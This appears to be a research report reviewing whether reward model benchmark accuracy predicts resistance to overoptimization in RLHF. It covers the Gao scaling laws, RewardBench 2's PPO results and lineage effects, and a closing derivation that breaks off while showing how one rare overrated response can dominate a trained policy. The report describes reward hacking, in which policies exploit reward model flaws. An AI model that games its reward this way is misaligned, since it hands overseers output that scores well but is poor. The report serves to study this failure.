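# Whether reward model benchmark accuracy predicts robustness under policy optimization

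## What do reward model benchmarks measure, and what counts as robustness?

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a judgment of how good the response is, usually as a number. Developers use reward models to train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a score for each and shifts toward the outputs that scored well. People cannot score outputs fast enough for this training, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, they compare a limited number of responses. A reward model learns to reproduce their choices, then scores the language model's outputs during training. Researchers call this language model the policy.

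A reward model imperfectly approximates human judgment, and training moves the policy toward whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses it overrates. Reward hacking occurs when the policy earns high scores with responses that are poor by the intended standard. Developers have to choose a reward model before training the policy, and they mostly choose by accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with responses already labeled better or worse. Accuracy is the share of those labels that the reward model reproduces. Whether high accuracy protects against reward hacking depends on what is in the test set and how one defines protection.

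### From ranked pairs to a score

The training data for a reward model are usually pairs. An annotator sees a prompt x with two responses and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. To turn such choices into scores, developers assume a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

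P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)].

The predicted probability that one response is preferred over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training minimizes log(1 + exp[r(x, rejected) − r(x, chosen)]) over the data. This loss is large when the rejected response has the higher score and close to zero when the chosen response leads by a wide margin. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers usually build a scalar reward model, by replacing a language model's last layers, which would predict the next word, with one linear layer that outputs a single number.

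Generative judges and verifiers do the same job. A generative judge is a language model that gives its verdict as text, with or without written reasoning first. A verifier decides whether an answer is correct, for instance by comparing it with a reference answer or by running a program against unit tests. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that verifiers for mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps and can misread the final answer, and that unit tests are always incomplete. This report uses "reward model" for all of these systems.

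### Ranking accuracy

Nearly every benchmark reports some form of ranking accuracy. Shang and colleagues define it for a set S of examples, each with a prompt x, one preferred response y⁺ and K rejected responses y₁⁻ to y_K⁻, where the preferred response is truly better than all the others:

accuracy = (number of examples in S with r(x, y⁺) > r(x, y_k⁻) for every k) / |S|.

The preferred response has to score higher than every rejected one. With K rejected responses, a reward model that gave out random scores would have an accuracy of 1/(K + 1), so chance accuracy is 50% with two responses in total and 25% with four. Comparing two accuracies therefore requires knowing how many rejected responses each test used. For example, *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists one Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters at 95.0% on pairs from the RewardBench 2 benchmark and at 87.6% in that benchmark's four-response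 format.

The formula counts a correct ranking the same whether the reward margin is small or large, gives every misranking equal weight, and leaves out responses outside S.

### What the benchmarks contain

Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench because the existing test sets were too noisy to be informative. Annotators disagree with one another so often that accuracy on the older preference data tops out between 60 and 70%. RewardBench instead collects pairs in which one response is better for a reason that someone can check. Its core has 2,985 of them in four sections:

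- Chat (358 pairs) mostly sets a strong language model's answer against a weak one's.
- Chat Hard (456) includes adversarial pairs in which the rejected response reads well but answers a slightly different question.
- Safety (740) tests for refusal of dangerous requests and for willingness to answer harmless ones that merely contain alarming words.
- Reasoning (1,431) pairs correct code with buggy code, and reference solutions in mathematics with wrong ones from a language model.

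Strong and weak models' answers tend to look different, so a reward model can tell them apart without judging content. To address this, *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses the same language model, GPT-4o, to generate both the right and the wrong response where possible, though harmful answers required an uncensored Llama model. Each response comes in three styles (short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting). The 1,327 prompts cover mathematics (529), safety (441), code (228) and chat (129). Pairing each of the three right versions with each of the three wrong ones gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Easy" accuracy is the average over comparisons in which the right answer has the more elaborate style, "normal" accuracy over those with matching styles, and "hard" accuracy over those in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

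In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" wrongly replaced by "entanglement". This pair counts as fully correct in ranking accuracy. But a longer version of the wrong sentence got 4.66, more than the correct one. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces results that show the same weakness across the whole benchmark. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, a reward model from the 2024 generation, scores 88.9% on the easy comparisons and 42.1% on the hard ones, which is below chance.

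*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) changed both the prompts and the format. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from real users, so a reward model can't have seen those in another test. In five of the six domains, each prompt has one correct response among four. These domains are factuality (475 prompts), precise instruction following, such as "answer without the letter u" (160), mathematics (183), safety (450), and focus, meaning whether the response stays on the question (495). The sixth domain, Ties, has 102 prompts with many right answers, such as a request to name a color of the rainbow. On these prompts, a reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one, and it gets further credit if the margin between right and wrong exceeds the spread among the right answers. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domains, so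 the 102 Ties prompts count as much as the 495 focus prompts.

The best-known comparable test for generative judges is *JudgeBench*. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built it by asking GPT-4o hard questions with known answers several times each and keeping those it answered correctly only some of the time. Each of the resulting 350 pairs has one correct and one subtly incorrect response, both from GPT-4o. A further 270 pairs come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026). The judge sees every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and contradictory verdicts count as errors. A judge that guessed at random each time would therefore score 25%, whereas a scalar model with random scores would score 50%, because its scores do not depend on the order.

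Scores on all these benchmarks go out of date quickly. When Liu and colleagues published RM-Bench in 2024, the best average score was about 70%. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 92.8% on RM-Bench, 84.1% on RewardBench 2 and 80.0% on JudgeBench, while the paper's own system scored 91.5%, 85.0% and 82.1%. *CLM-as-a-Judge* reports 97.6% on the original RewardBench for the Skywork model it tested, which leaves little room to distinguish good reward models from better ones. These scores come from researchers' own runs, not leaderboards, and the protocols differ. *CLM-as-a-Judge*, for example, scored only 70% of the items and kept the rest for calibration.

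### How optimization uses a reward model

A benchmark fixes the responses in advance. Optimization goes looking for high-scoring ones, and it can do so in two main ways.

Best-of-n sampling involves no training. The policy writes n responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. How far this moves the output from the policy's ordinary behavior has an exact answer in terms of KL divergence, the average, over the new distribution of responses, of the logarithm of how much more probable each response has become. Suppose a fraction u of the policy's responses to a prompt score below a given response. Ignoring ties, best-of-n multiplies that response's probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected responses gives

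KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Using natural logarithms, the formula gives a distance of 4.16 − 0.98 = 3.2 nats for n = 64 and 6.93 − 1.00 = 5.9 nats for n = 1,024, so taking 16 times as many samples less than doubles the distance. The formula does not depend on the reward model, so a good and a bad reward model move the output equally far at the same n. This makes best-of-n convenient for comparing them.

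Policy gradient methods, such as PPO, RLOO and GRPO, change the policy itself. In each cycle, the policy samples responses, the reward model scores them, and an update to the policy's parameters makes responses with above-average reward more likely and the rest less likely. Best-of-n can only select from what the initial policy already writes, but after many updates a trained policy may produce responses that the initial one would almost never have written and that no benchmark author saw. Developers often limit this drift with a KL penalty, so that training maximizes the average reward minus a coefficient times the KL divergence from a reference policy, usually the initial one.

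### The gold-reward method

Tracking how optimization affects true quality requires measuring it at every stage, and collecting that many human ratings is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as true quality. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers held back 10% of them for validation and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies, using best-of-n and PPO, and measured the gold score throughout.

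The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose, flattened and then fell. The name for this is overoptimization, and the best-of-n curves fit a simple form. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and with the initial policy's gold score set to zero,

R(d) = d(α − βd).

Here α is the initial slope, and β determines how quickly the gains from optimization shrink. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) with a gold score of α²/(4β). Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it still held at n = 60,000, about 10 nats. For PPO they found a different form, d(α − β log d). Proxies that were larger or trained on more data reached higher gold scores and degraded less.

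The policies and reward models were from the older GPT-3 family, but several side results are still useful for interpreting newer work. PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same effect, so KL values are not comparable between methods. In this setup, the KL penalty acted like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at any given distance, though the researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. They also tested an idea close to the one behind benchmarks, that two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs would be equally robust regardless of their size and amount of data, but they describe the evidence for it as weak. Their held-out pairs were also about as favorable as such pairs can be, because the gold model labeled them and the policy wrote them, and neither is true of a public benchmark.

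The method is limited because the gold model is itself a language model with blind spots, which a proxy trained on its labels may inherit. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by working in mathematics, where the correctness of an answer can serve as ground truth alongside a gold reward model.

### Five outcomes that go by one name

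A claim that a benchmark "predicts downstream performance" can refer to any of several quantities. Final policy quality is the gold reward when optimization ends, and peak quality is the highest gold reward reached during optimization. Policy regret is the gold reward lost by optimizing the proxy instead of the gold reward. Decline from peak is peak quality minus final quality. The proxy–gold gap is the amount by which the proxy score overstates the gold score, once both are on a common scale.

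These can conflict. The table compares two invented reward models under best-of-n sampling up to n = 1,024, using the formula of Gao and colleagues. Reward model A has α = 1.4 and β = 0.4, and B has α = 0.6 and β = 0.1. The final proxy scores (2.90 for A and 1.10 for B) and the gold score that direct optimization would reach (2.00) are also invented.

| Outcome | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
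| Final policy quality | 1.04 | 0.87 | A |
| Peak quality up to n = 1,024 | 1.23 | 0.87 | A |
| Policy regret | 0.96 | 1.13 | A |
| Decline from peak | 0.19 | 0 | B |
| Proxy–gold gap at the end | 1.86 | 0.23 | B |

Reward model A produces the better policy but is also the one the policy exploits. A developer who can measure true quality would choose A and stop near n = 57, where its curve peaks, losing no quality to exploitation. With only the proxy score, the developer couldn't tell when quality had peaked.

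Only the decline and the gap measure hacking directly. Low final quality and high regret can have other causes. For example, a reward model that gives almost the same score to every response barely changes the policy, which then stays mediocre without exploiting anything. The gap also needs careful interpretation, because noise alone can produce it. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy that equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, in proportion to its share of the variance. If the noise and the gold reward have equal variance, half of the apparent gain is real. The proxy overstates quality, but further optimization never lowers the gold reward. A fall in the gold reward therefore means that the proxy has a worse kind of error than this noise.

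The studies that test benchmarks against training measure different outcomes. Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models and report each policy's best intermediate checkpoint, averaged over nine tasks, so their results reflect peak quality and would not reveal a later collapse. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) measures policy regret, estimated in practice as the gold reward gained by training on the proxy divided by the gold reward gained by training on the gold model. A value of 1 means nothing was lost. Higher is better despite the name, so a positive correlation between accuracy and "regret" means that policies trained on more accurate reward models tended to do better. Kim and colleagues come closest to measuring reward hacking, with γ, the normalized area between the proxy and gold curves. Malik and colleagues also used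 a KL penalty, while Wen and colleagues used none. Such a penalty holds the policy close to its starting point, which may keep it from exploiting a reward model's flaws.

Downstream performance and overoptimization are different outcomes, but they are easy to conflate. Kim and colleagues open with the finding that benchmark scores correlate weakly with downstream performance, then warn that relying on such benchmarks can accelerate overoptimization. The warning may well be true, but it does not follow from the finding, and they needed γ to investigate it.

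Most of this evidence consists of correlations across a group of reward models. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings of the models, such as by benchmark score and by policy quality. It is 1 when the two orders match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. r² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit on the other accounts for, so an ordinary (Pearson) correlation of 0.7 corresponds to an r² of 0.49. The measured correlations are often weak, and the groups are small. Kim and colleagues compare 14 reward models, and Malik and colleagues compare 17 for PPO. With so few models, a Pearson correlation must reach roughly 0.5 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

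## Do reward models with higher benchmark scores train better policies?

Reward models with higher benchmark scores train better policies up to a point. Those that fail a benchmark badly train bad policies, and ranking reward models by accuracy gives an order similar to their ranking in best-of-n sampling. Accuracy is much worse at predicting which of several good reward models will work best in reinforcement learning, and in one set of PPO runs the highest scorers trained some of the worst policies. These findings come from small experiments that tested at most 17 reward models in training.

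### The first comparisons, in 2024

Researchers began comparing benchmark scores with the performance of trained policies soon after RewardBench appeared. According to Malik and colleagues' summary, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison et al., 2024) found that reward models with different benchmark accuracies did about equally well in PPO.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, asked people to judge the trained policies. They took nine public reward models and trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each, keeping everything else the same. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of responses by making the chosen one more likely relative to the rejected one. The initial policy generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model ranked them. The highest-ranked response became the chosen one. The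 rejected one was the response at a randomly drawn rank, which was the same for all nine reward models.

They then placed the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two anonymous answers to their own question and vote for the better one. They collected 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024. The policies scored between 1,172 and 1,216, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way. On the scale such ratings usually follow, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, the best policy would win about 56% of its votes against the worst. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 1,178 before any of this training, so five of the reward models improved it and the other four left it about the same. Larger reward models did not consistently train better policies. The largest, Nemotron with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring policy, and the 7-billion-parameter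 InternLM2 reward model trained a clearly better policy (1,204) than the 20-billion-parameter version (1,173).

To find which measurements would have predicted these results, Frick and colleagues tested 12 metrics across 12 domains, using 16,038 pairs that Chatbot Arena users had voted on and 2,555 prompts with checkable answers. Plain accuracy on the human votes predicted the results best, with a Pearson correlation of 0.77. How closely a reward model's ranking of 20 well-known language models matched the voters' ranking had almost no correlation with the outcome. A reward model can rank models correctly while misjudging many single responses, because the errors average out over thousands of comparisons. The errors don't average out in the same way during training, since the policy learns from single responses.

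This is good evidence that more accurate reward models train better policies, and it comes from human judgment instead of a gold model. But the correlation of 0.77 probably overstates the relationship. With nine policies, a correlation must reach about 0.67 to be significant, and Frick and colleagues picked this one from a large number of combinations after seeing the results. The test pairs, most of the training prompts and the final votes also came from the same website, and a developer will rarely have a benchmark that matches the intended use so closely.

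Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes. The negative sign may be due to chance, because the researchers had selected reward models that did well on RewardBench, so the nine differed little on it. Developers may also have tuned their reward models to the benchmark. Malik and colleagues later found that scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 agreed less well for other developers' reward models than for their own, which they read as a possible sign of such tuning.

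### Ten reward models that differ in one respect

Public reward models differ in base model, training data and much else, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of accuracy. Wen and colleagues built ten reward models that differ only in the share of training labels they flipped. They trained all ten from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same set of about 105,000 preference pairs, pooled from eight public datasets. They arranged the flips so that a reward model with 10% of its labels flipped and another with 25% would disagree on exactly 15% of the training pairs.

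Each of the ten reward models served as the gold standard with the other nine as proxies, which makes 90 pairings. Accuracy here is the share of RewardBench pairs that the proxy ranks in the same order as the gold model, so the test has no labeling errors. The researchers optimized Llama-3-8B-Instruct against every reward model, both by best-of-n with n = 1,280 and by PPO without a KL penalty, and measured the results on the 2,733 distinct prompts in RewardBench.

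The normalized drop ratio estimates policy regret by dividing the gain in gold reward from optimizing against the proxy by the gain from optimizing against the gold model with the same settings. If those gains are 1.5 and 2 points, the ratio is 0.75. A ratio of 1 means no loss, 0 means the policy trained on the proxy gained nothing, and a negative ratio means it ended up worse than it began.

| Link between accuracy and drop ratio | Best-of-1,280 | PPO |
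|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate proxy's policy | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The last row is the closest to a developer's actual decision. It shows the reciprocal rank, among the nine policies, of the one trained with the most accurate proxy, averaged over the gold models. A value of 1 would mean that the most accurate proxy always trained the best policy, and choosing at random would give 0.31. The PPO value of 0.52 is about what would result if the most accurate proxy's policy always ranked second, so picking that proxy was clearly better than guessing but often did not yield the best policy.

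Wen and colleagues call the correlation "weak", though most people would call 0.61 or 0.75 moderate to strong. "Weak" better describes how well accuracy guides a choice between individual reward models, because models with similar accuracy had quite different drop ratios. A straight-line fit on accuracy accounts for about 41% of the variation in the drop ratio in PPO and 57% in best-of-n. The remaining variation matters when a developer is choosing between two reward models with nearly the same score.

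These figures may also be higher than a developer should expect. Random label flips make a reward model worse overall, but they don't bias it toward long answers or confident phrasing, as real training data might. Accuracy and policy quality therefore both depend on the share of flipped labels, which almost guarantees a correlation between them. Choosing among reward models that differ in other ways is harder.

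Wen and colleagues partly tested this, using only best-of-n. They trained one set of reward models from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and another on increasing fractions of the same data, from a tenth to all of it. The correlation between accuracy and best-of-n performance was much lower in the set that differed in data, possibly because those reward models had such similar accuracies. They also compared public reward models' RewardBench scores with the quality of best-of-32 responses to MT-Bench chat questions, as graded by GPT-4o. The relationship was again positive, but reward models with similar accuracy still gave noticeably different results. The choice of test prompts and responses also changes the correlation.

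The PPO figure is less certain than its two decimal places suggest. All 90 pairings come from only ten PPO runs, so one unlucky run affects many of them. In an appendix, the researchers repeated the PPO analysis with the same reward models and several KL penalties:

| KL penalty coefficient | Spearman correlation | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
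| 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.38 |

They conclude that a moderate penalty makes training more stable and therefore more predictable, but limits the gains that would distinguish the best proxy's policy from the others. This may be right, but the row with no penalty shows 0.48 when it should reproduce the main result of 0.61, and the discrepancy isn't explained. If the same setup can produce either figure, the gap between best-of-n and PPO in the main experiment (0.75 against 0.61) is barely larger than the apparent noise.

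### RewardBench 2's downstream tests

Malik and colleagues tested reward models that differ in the ways real candidates do. They trained 120 models, varying the base model, preference data, learning rate and number of passes through the data. They also flipped the preferences in some of the data to produce bad models for comparison.

The researchers tested 113 reward models with best-of-n sampling. The policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that had been trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. It wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and chat. The researchers scored each reward model by the quality of the responses it selected. These scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' RewardBench 2 averages. The benchmark's factuality section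 was the best single predictor, and its mathematics section was especially good at predicting results in mathematics and coding. The focus and ties sections were weaker predictors, perhaps because none of the seven tests requires those skills.

The 0.87 figure is partly due to the choice of policy. The researchers also tried stronger policies, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but too many of the 16 responses were already correct for the choice of reward model to make much difference. The figure therefore applies when the policy has plenty of room to improve and its responses vary a lot in quality.

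PPO gave different results. The team trained Tulu 3 8B SFT against 17 of the reward models, with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.05 taken from Ivison and colleagues. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 over nine tests. The version its developers had trained with DPO scored 60.3.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 built from Tulu models, with Tulu data or a mix | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
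| 3 built from Tulu, with flipped preferences | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| 2 built from Tulu, with only Skywork data | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| 3 built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The benchmark scores of the nine reward models in the first row span 19 points, but their policies' scores differ by at most 1.2 points. The lowest-scoring reward model (49.8) produced a policy that scored 60.2, slightly above the 59.8 from the highest-scoring one (68.7). The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.6.

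The three reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and did best in best-of-16 sampling, but they barely helped in PPO. The top scorer of all 17, at 72.9, raised the policy's score from 54.1 to 54.5. A reward model with flipped preferences and a benchmark score of 42.0 produced a policy that scored 56.4, though that reward model had the advantage of coming from the same model family as the policy.

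Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should share its lineage with the policy, meaning that both should descend from the same post-trained model. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct count as different lineages even though both come from the Llama 3.1 8B base model and differ only in their later training. A mismatch between the reward model's training data and the PPO prompts also hurt the policy, but less. PPO used prompts from the Tulu preference data, and the two Tulu-based reward models trained only on Skywork data produced policies that scored 1 to 4 points below the others. The lineage gap persisted when the researchers reran PPO with those reward models and a weaker KL penalty.

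The correlation also depends on which reward models are included. Calculated from the published scores, the Pearson correlation between RewardBench 2 and PPO results is 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but −0.72 without the three that have flipped preferences. For best-of-16, the corresponding correlations are 0.92 and 0.66.

Dropping the worst reward models should lower the correlation somewhat, because a narrower range of scores lowers any correlation. The standard formula for this effect predicts a fall from 0.92 to about 0.63 for best-of-16, close to what happened. For PPO it predicts a fall from 0.72 to about 0.35, which doesn't explain why the correlation changed sign. The table shows fairly clearly that the mismatched reward models caused that change. The same pattern appears with RM-Bench, the original RewardBench and the benchmark of Frick and colleagues, so it is not specific to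 RewardBench 2.

It is unclear why lineage matters so much. The Llama-based reward models were the best of the 17 at choosing among the initial policy's responses, so the problem must have arisen during training rather than from an inability to identify good Tulu responses. Malik and colleagues scored eight language models' responses to 977 prompts and found a possible clue: reward models tend to rate responses from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do. A Llama-based reward model might therefore pull a Tulu policy toward habits that don't suit it, but this is a conjecture that they did not test.

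### Taking the recipe instead of the checkpoint

Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to "take the recipe" of a high-scoring reward model, meaning its preference data and training settings, instead of using the finished checkpoint. Developers would apply that recipe to a model from the same lineage as the policy, even if the resulting reward model scores lower.

The paper's own runs illustrate this advice. One recipe combined the Tulu and Skywork preference data, with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and one pass through the data. Applied to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it produced two reward models that scored 72.9 and 71.9 on the benchmark, and the policies trained with them reached 54.5 and 55.8. Applied to Tulu 3 8B SFT, it produced a reward model that scored 67.9, four to five points lower, but the policy trained with it reached 60.4, about five points higher.

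Benchmarks can therefore help a developer compare datasets and training settings while holding the base model fixed. They are less useful for comparing finished reward models with different origins, which is what most people use a leaderboard for. A drawback of the advice is that it requires training a new reward model for each new family of policies. The evidence for it also comes from only one policy, one optimizer and reward models that share a tokenizer with the policy, because the team found other combinations complicated to set up.

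Malik and colleagues conclude that benchmark accuracy is a prerequisite for good RLHF training but does not guarantee it. The lack of a guarantee is well supported, and their results also give some support to accuracy being a prerequisite. Among reward models that shared the policy's lineage and were trained on the Tulu preference data, a score of 6.1 went with a policy that fell 16 points below its starting level. A score of 21.9 went with no improvement, 42.0 with a gain of about 2 points, and scores of 49.8 and above with a gain of about 6. The benchmark is therefore useful for telling these reward models apart before running PPO.

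Further accuracy may still be useful despite the plateau above 49.8. All nine policies ended close to the 60.3 that DPO had reached with similar data. A policy of this size, trained with these prompts and this KL penalty, may be unable to score much higher on these nine tests with any reward model. Harder tasks or longer training might reveal differences and exploits that this setup hides.

A developer choosing among the 14 reward models without flipped preferences would have done better with the lowest-scoring model than with the highest-scoring one, so "prerequisite" can't simply mean that reward models with higher scores are better.

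### Why best-of-n is easier to predict

Both Wen et al. and Malik et al. found that reward model accuracy predicts performance better for best-of-n than for PPO. Wen et al. attribute this to best-of-n being "more localized and stable".

Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as it was under the initial policy. Suppose the reward model badly overrates a kind of response that the policy produces once in 100,000 attempts. Best-of-16 will return it at most 16 times in 100,000, and even best-of-1,280 will return it in at most 1.3% of cases. PPO has no such limit. Once the policy samples the response and receives a high reward, each update can make it more common, until it appears in most answers. A benchmark with a few thousand ordinary responses may therefore contain no example of a flaw that hardly affects best-of-n but that PPO can greatly amplify.

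Best-of-n and PPO also use different information from the reward model. Best-of-n, like ranking accuracy, depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling the high scores and leaving the low ones alone, without changing the order, would affect neither the benchmark result nor which responses are selected. PPO also responds to the size of the differences between scores, which determines how strongly each response changes the policy. Two reward models can therefore have the same accuracy and select the same responses in best-of-n, but produce different policies when used for PPO.

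Training also adds variation that no measurement of the reward model alone could predict. Best-of-n treats each prompt as a separate problem with a definite answer, but in PPO all prompts share one set of parameters, so what the policy learns from mathematics questions can change how it handles safety questions. The result also varies with the learning rate, the random seed and when training stops. The unexplained difference between 0.48 and 0.61 in Wen and colleagues' two analyses gives an idea of how large this variation may be.

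Best-of-n sampling also resembles the benchmark. In most of RewardBench 2, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. In the best-of-16 experiment, it had to pick a good response out of 16, often on questions with a definite right answer. The correlation of 0.87 still shows that the skill carries over to new prompts and to another model's responses. But the two tests measure much the same skill, and with 16 samples the KL divergence from the initial policy is only 1.8 nats.

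The DPO experiment by Frick and colleagues is closer to best-of-n than to PPO because the reward model scored 16 responses from the initial policy and none that the policy wrote later. Training therefore had little opportunity to find new exploits, which may partly explain why accuracy was a good predictor there. The researchers acknowledge that PPO could be more prone to overoptimization and might require different qualities in a reward model.

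### Weak reward models in image generation

In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, a paper on text-to-image models, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose that reward models which predict human preferences poorly are more prone to reward hacking. They measured how often four reward models agreed with people's choices between images. They call CLIP (60.3%) and HPS (72.9%) weak, and ICT (87.6%) and HP (88.5%) strong.

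They then trained an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, on all four rewards at once. Every 100 steps, GPT-4o checked the images for signs of breakdown. At step 200 it found oversaturated colors and vertical stripes and attributed them to HPS, so the system removed HPS and went back to an earlier checkpoint. At step 600 it found pixelated textures, attributed them to CLIP and removed that too. The run continued with ICT and HP to step 800 without visible problems.

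The two weak reward models failed and the two strong ones did not, as Ba and colleagues had expected. This is thin evidence, because they assume the link between weakness and hacking, and the result comes from a single run with four reward models. In that run, HPS failed well before CLIP, although HPS is the more accurate of the two. GPT-4o made its attributions by comparing the images with examples of how each reward model typically breaks down. The researchers had collected such examples for all four, so the strong reward models can evidently be hacked too, given enough optimization.

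The paper's other results are mixed. When the researchers trained on one reward at a time, they counted the images that all four reward models rated below the untrained generator's. The share was 10.2% after training on ICT, 9.1% for CLIP, 4.1% for HP and 3.1% for HPS. ICT, one of the strong reward models, therefore did worst, and HPS, one of the weak ones, did best. However, this is an imperfect measure of hacking, because hacking normally raises the optimized reward and the measure counts only images on which that reward fell along with the others.

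Human comparisons give more support to the idea that more accurate reward models train better policies, though the evidence is indirect. Ten annotators preferred images from Ba and colleagues' full method to those from the untrained generator 76% of the time, to those from training on HPS alone 74% of the time, and to those from training on HP alone 61% of the time. Training on HP, the more accurate of the two, thus seems to have improved the images, while training on HPS made little difference.

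Applying these results directly to language models would be unwise. Ba and colleagues computed how each small change to an image would alter the reward and used this to adjust the generator, rather than using a policy gradient. Their optimizer could therefore be led directly to the reward model's flaws. A policy gradient method uses only the final score of each response, so it has to find flaws by trial and error.

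### Which of these studies measured hacking

Most of these studies measured the policy's final quality. Frick and colleagues used human votes, and Malik and colleagues used nine test averages. Neither set of results includes the reward that the policies earned in training, so it is impossible to tell whether the Llama-based reward models failed because the policy exploited them or because it learned very little from them. Either would leave the policy near its starting level.

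Frick and colleagues observed overoptimization in best-of-n sampling, where they had reward models choose among up to 32 programs and checked the choices with unit tests. With many of the reward models, the selected programs eventually got worse as the number of candidates grew. They summarized curves of performance against number of candidates by their highest point, their end point and their distance from a perfect choice, but accuracy predicted the human votes better than these measures did. They suggest that such measures may matter more for training methods with a higher risk of overoptimization than DPO.

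The drop ratio of Wen and colleagues is also a measure of quality, relative to what the gold model would have achieved. In a separate analysis, again with best-of-n, they compared the gold reward with the proxy reward to see how much of the apparent gain was real. If the proxy's only error is independent, normally distributed noise, and the gold reward is normally distributed too, accuracy determines the answer completely. They solved the equations numerically, but the relationship has a simple form:

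real share of the gain = sin²[180° × (accuracy − 0.5)].

An accuracy of 75% would mean that half of the gain is real, and 90% accuracy would mean that about 90% is.

Some of the measured values did not lie on this curve. The gold reward hardly fell as optimization continued when the gold model was the one with no flipped labels. With the 15% flipped-label model as gold, it declined noticeably for nearly every proxy, including proxies about as accurate as some in the first case. Independent noise cannot produce such a decline, so these proxies had errors of another kind, which their accuracy did not reveal.

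Ba and colleagues checked the images themselves for reward hacking, but only in the one joint run and with an optimizer that language model developers seldom use. Wen and colleagues and Malik and colleagues trained language models with PPO and related reward model accuracy to policy quality, but their experiments do not show how much the reward overstated that quality.

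## How can a reward model score well and still contain an exploit?

Benchmark accuracy is an average over responses chosen in advance. Optimization increasingly favors the responses that the reward model scores highest, and overrated responses tend to be concentrated among these. A flaw too rare to affect the average can therefore end up in most of the policy's output. The number of errors matters less than their size and whether they occur on poor responses.

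### One exploit in a thousand responses

Suppose a reward model ranks a policy's responses perfectly, except that one response in 1,000 is an exploit, a bad response that it scores above everything else. About 0.2% of response pairs sampled from the policy would include an exploit, so accuracy on such pairs would be 99.8%. If the 2,985 pairs in RewardBench came from this policy, about six would contain the exploit. For a reward model with an accuracy near 90%, the sampling error on a test of that size is about half a percentage point, enough to hide a 0.2-point loss. Benchmark responses also mostly come from other language models, which may never produce the exploit.

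Best-of-n returns the exploit whenever at least one of the n samples contains it. The probability of this is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 6% for n = 64 and 63% for n = 1,000.

For training with a KL penalty, the best possible policy has a known form, which *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) also uses in its proofs. If π₀ is the initial policy and β is the penalty coefficient, the optimum is

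π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp[r(x, y)/β].

Suppose that the exploit scores 5 units above the other responses, which all score the same. Its probability is then

0.001·exp(5/β) / [0.999 + 0.001·exp(5/β)],

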